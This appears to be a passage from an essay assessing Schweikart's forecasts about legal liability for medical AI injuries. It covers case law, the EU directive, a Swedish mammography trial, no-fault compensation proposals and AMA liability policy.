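Schweikart's account of the problem has held up better than his list of solutions. As he expected, patients struggle to prove what went wrong inside software. But some judges now treat software as a product, and neither AI personhood nor common enterprise liability seems to have become law.

### What other authors take from him

Authors who cite Schweikart on medical AI mostly borrow his description of the legal problem. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, uses two situations from Schweikart's 2021 article to explain how physicians could face malpractice claims. In one, a physician overrides the AI, and the patient is injured and argues that the AI's recommendation was the standard of care. In the other, the physician follows a recommendation that turns out to be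 wrong, and the patient argues that the physician should not have relied on it. Schweikart had raised both situations as questions, and Drabiak added the patients' arguments.

Drabiak also credits Schweikart with points he took from others, such as Matthew Scherer's observation about uncoordinated development. Drabiak once cites him for the idea that developers intend AI tools to drive or replace physicians' judgment, although he wrote that most medical AI assists physicians.

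Drabiak goes further than Schweikart did on hospital liability. A hospital must make sure that its physicians are competent, so it might itself be negligent if it never trained its radiologists to use an AI system.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technology in Health Care* (2020), Kamensky relies on the 2019 article to explain black-box AI and the main kinds of tort claim. Kamensky also cites it for the claim that about 86% of health care providers use AI, but the underlying survey included technology vendors and life science companies. Kamensky was a law student at DePaul, as was Schweikart's co-author Hannah Sullivan, probably in the same year, so this citation is weak evidence of wider influence.

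### Is existing law enough?

In 2019, Sullivan and Schweikart called current legal models "insufficient" for injuries from black-box AI. The best test of that claim so far is a study by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and Neel Guha, then a Stanford student in law and computer science. It appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2024, and a policy brief followed in February.

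Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases for *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in and outside health care. They included ordinary software because courts had decided so few AI cases. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello called the courts' signals on AI "pretty faint".

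The medical cases fell into three groups:

- **Software that manages care.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program had a defective interface, which led physicians to think they had scheduled medication when they had not.
- **Software that physicians consult.** In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal". The patient died weeks later.
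- **Software inside devices.** In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine.

*Sampson* is the case closest to the misread mammogram. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the software's answer or reached the right one themselves. But it dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The developer's license left the final decision to physicians, and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

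Across the cases, Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often failed when they could not identify a specific design defect. Proving that the software made an error was not enough without showing how and why. This supports Schweikart's worry about claims against developers. But most of the software was not AI, and experts could, in principle, read it line by line, so opacity cannot fully explain why plaintiffs failed. Defects are harder to identify in a neural network than in this kind of software.

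The study also raises a difficulty for patients who sue over poor training data. Because AI works better for some groups than others, a patient may find it hard to prove that her physician should have known it was unreliable for her in particular.

Newer cases do not settle the matter. Lawsuits over health-related AI were mostly at an early stage in August 2026 and had produced no rulings on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The suits it describes concern insurers that used AI to deny coverage, or consumer apps and chatbots, rather than physicians who relied on AI. Mello said in The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025) that courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues but would take time and be inconsistent at first.

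"Insufficient" was therefore too sweeping, at least for claims against physicians.

### Is software a product?

The 2019 article wrongly said that only an AI system's hardware would count as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some health software from device regulation, but not software that analyzes medical images, as Drabiak explains. A program that reads mammograms is therefore a device under federal law. That status does not necessarily block a patient's lawsuit, because federal preemption is strongest for devices that have gone through the FDA's full premarket approval, and image-reading software usually goes through a shorter review.

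Courts are divided on whether software is a "product" in tort law. Many have applied products liability only to tangible things, such as cars and drugs, reasoning that software is a service or that strict liability for the ideas it conveys would threaten free speech. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts have more recently treated software as a product when a developer mass-markets its own design and the harm comes from features the developer controls.

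The main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user. A federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age verification, but dismissed parts of the products liability claim that rested on what the chatbot had said. It also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because the chatbot was allegedly built on Google's language model.

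This distinction could be hard to apply in the mammogram case. The patient would argue that the system's detection threshold was badly designed, while the developer might reply that "no cancer found" was only information for the radiologist. The *Garcia* court did not say which description courts should accept for a diagnostic tool.

Lawmakers have begun to address the question too. The AI LEAD Act, which US senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

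The directive also addresses the black box problem by letting a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would not help an American patient, but it shows that lawmakers can ease the burden of proof without making AI a legal person. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that American products liability can also adapt, with the regulation of medical products as a model. Schweikart's 2021 view that the status of software was an open question has held up much better than his 2019 view.

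### Could a radiologist be negligent for not using AI?

Schweikart's safest prediction was that the standard of care would change, mainly by requiring physicians to check AI before relying on it. *Sampson* suggests that courts can consider such a duty under ordinary malpractice law. He also cited a warning by Danny Tobey and Allie Cohen that physicians might become liable for failing to follow an AI's recommendation.

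Breast screening is a good test of that warning. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

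A trial result could gradually change the custom and guidelines that expert witnesses rely on, but it does not itself set a legal standard. This trial compared AI with two human readers, the usual arrangement in much of Europe. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the trial does not directly measure what AI would add to American practice.

Even if using AI became the standard of care, a patient would have to prove that it would have made a difference in her case. The usual test is whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Taken at face value, the 12% reduction falls well short of that, because it means AI would have prevented only about one in eight of the cancers that surfaced between screenings. She would do better to run her old scan through the system and see whether it flagged the tumor, which would not require anyone to explain how the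 system worked.

Jurors may also punish radiologists who have AI and disagree with it. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that people in a study led by Brown University researchers saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality that AI had detected. Sara Gerke, whose work Schweikart used in 2021, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest course for now was to use AI to confirm a physician's judgment rather than replace it. She expects that jurors may eventually see following AI as the reasonable choice. The study supports Schweikart's view that AI would change what people expect of physicians, although it measured judgments about hypothetical cases rather than actual verdicts.

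### Personhood and common enterprise liability

Schweikart expected the law to settle on a mix of approaches that included AI personhood and common enterprise liability. No American legislature or court appears to have adopted either for medical injuries, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying personhood to AI.

Utah shows that lawmakers can give AI more independence without making it a legal person. Its AI policy office has a pilot that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions independently, according to the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution proposing model laws against such uses. The resolution also mentions a bill in Congress that would let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. Neither the pilot nor the bill means that a patient could sue the software. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), Richard Anderson,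 who heads a malpractice insurer, said the legal system had almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

Common enterprise liability is still mainly a scholarly idea. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) discusses its use for diagnostic AI. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a related rule under which manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. Hospitals could count as deployers, so his rule is closer to the 2019 version of Schweikart's remedy than to the 2021 one. *Garcia* suggests that courts can sometimes hold several companies liable under ordinary rules about component makers, though the plaintiff still has to prove a defect. Schweikart was writing about "the coming decades", so it is too early to call his forecast wrong, but nothing so far suggests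 that it is coming true.

### Peter Sie's no-fault alternative

Peter Sie rejects extending tort law to cover these injuries. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (October 2025), Sie argues from civil recourse theory, which holds that tort law exists so that people who have been wronged can hold the wrongdoer to account. On this view, a patient has no tort claim, however badly she was hurt, unless she can show that someone breached a duty owed to her. Sie therefore objects to strict enterprise liability, which would make companies pay without such a breach.

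Sie does not want to leave the patient with nothing, so he proposes a separate no-fault program for medical AI injuries, modeled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* explains that this federal program can pay people injured by most routine vaccines without proof of fault, while federal law limits lawsuits against the manufacturers. A tax on vaccines funds the program. It presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and appeared within a set time. Sie also thinks medical AI has significant benefits and that fear of liability should not discourage people from making or using it.

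The program would spare the patient with the misread mammogram the hardest parts of a lawsuit: proving that the radiologist was careless, finding a defect in the software and working out which company was responsible. But if the program followed the vaccine model closely, she might lose some of her right to sue the developer.

She would probably still have to prove causation, and here the comparison with vaccines is weak. A vaccine injury is a new harm, but a missed cancer was already there, so the program would have to decide how much worse the delay had made it. It would also have to decide which missed cancers should count. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening missed almost a fifth of cancers. Paying for all such cases could be very expensive, but paying only when a good system should have found the tumor would bring back something like a test of fault.

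The program could also treat similar patients differently. A woman whose radiologist missed her cancer while using AI could receive compensation, but a woman whose radiologist did not use AI would have to prove negligence. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) avoid this problem in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* by treating AI as another reason to adopt no-fault compensation for medical errors generally.

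Sie's plan would serve Schweikart's stated goal of redress for injured patients more directly than a new standard of care would. Its main drawback is weaker deterrence, unless developers with worse safety records had to pay more into the fund. Schweikart doesn't consider such a program in either article, although the Petrie-Flom Center (2017), a health law center at Harvard, had already published a post discussing the vaccine program in connection with medical AI.

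### The AMA and the contest over liability

The AMA has taken the physicians' side in the contest that Schweikart predicted. Its policy, reproduced in an appendix to the AMA resolution, places liability on whoever is best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. It includes these points:

- Developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry suitable insurance.
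- Anyone who requires physicians to use an AI system must take on the liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk.
- Physicians should not be liable for a system's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.
- Physicians should not face penalties for declining to use AI while regulation, evidence and standards of care are still changing.

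The first two points date from 2019. MedTech Dive reported at the time that the AMA would push for AI developers, not physicians, to be held accountable. The policy is narrower than that summary, because it specifically assigns this duty to developers only for autonomous systems. Software that reads mammograms and advises a radiologist would fall under the vaguer rule about who can best prevent harm.

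The AMA's position also differs from Schweikart's. He had argued that current law needed to change, but in 2023 the AMA said that physicians' liability for using AI should be limited and follow current legal approaches, according to HIT Consultant (2023). The 2019 policy and the later one on physicians' liability both cite reports by the AMA's Board of Trustees, and no source credits Schweikart with either policy.

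CEJA, the ethics council he worked for, has been less visible on AI. No title on the AMA's list of the council's reports from 2007 to 2025 mentions AI, though the November 2021 amendments to four opinions, including one on ethical innovation, may bear on it. None of the four CEJA items in the AMA's *Report of Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2026) has a title about AI either, but separate resolutions dealt with AI in physician-led teams and privacy in AI note-taking software.

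Developers have support too. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would give them conditional protection from lawsuits when professionals such as physicians use their products. Schweikart was right about the contest over liability, but it had started before his 2021 article, and his employer was already taking part. Physicians seem to be losing for now, as AJMC (2026) reported in March that legal responsibility still rests largely with them.

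One of the AMA's goals may make this harder to change. The AMA announced that its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 saying that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. But in *Sampson*, the physicians' control over the final decision helped the developer escape a negligence claim. The more firmly physicians insist on making the final decision, the easier it may be for developers to argue that physicians should also bear the liability.

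Schweikart left hospitals out of his forecast, but they may settle part of the dispute by contract. Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market in which many developers compete for hospitals' business. They advise hospitals to negotiate terms under which developers pay for errors in an AI system's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse.
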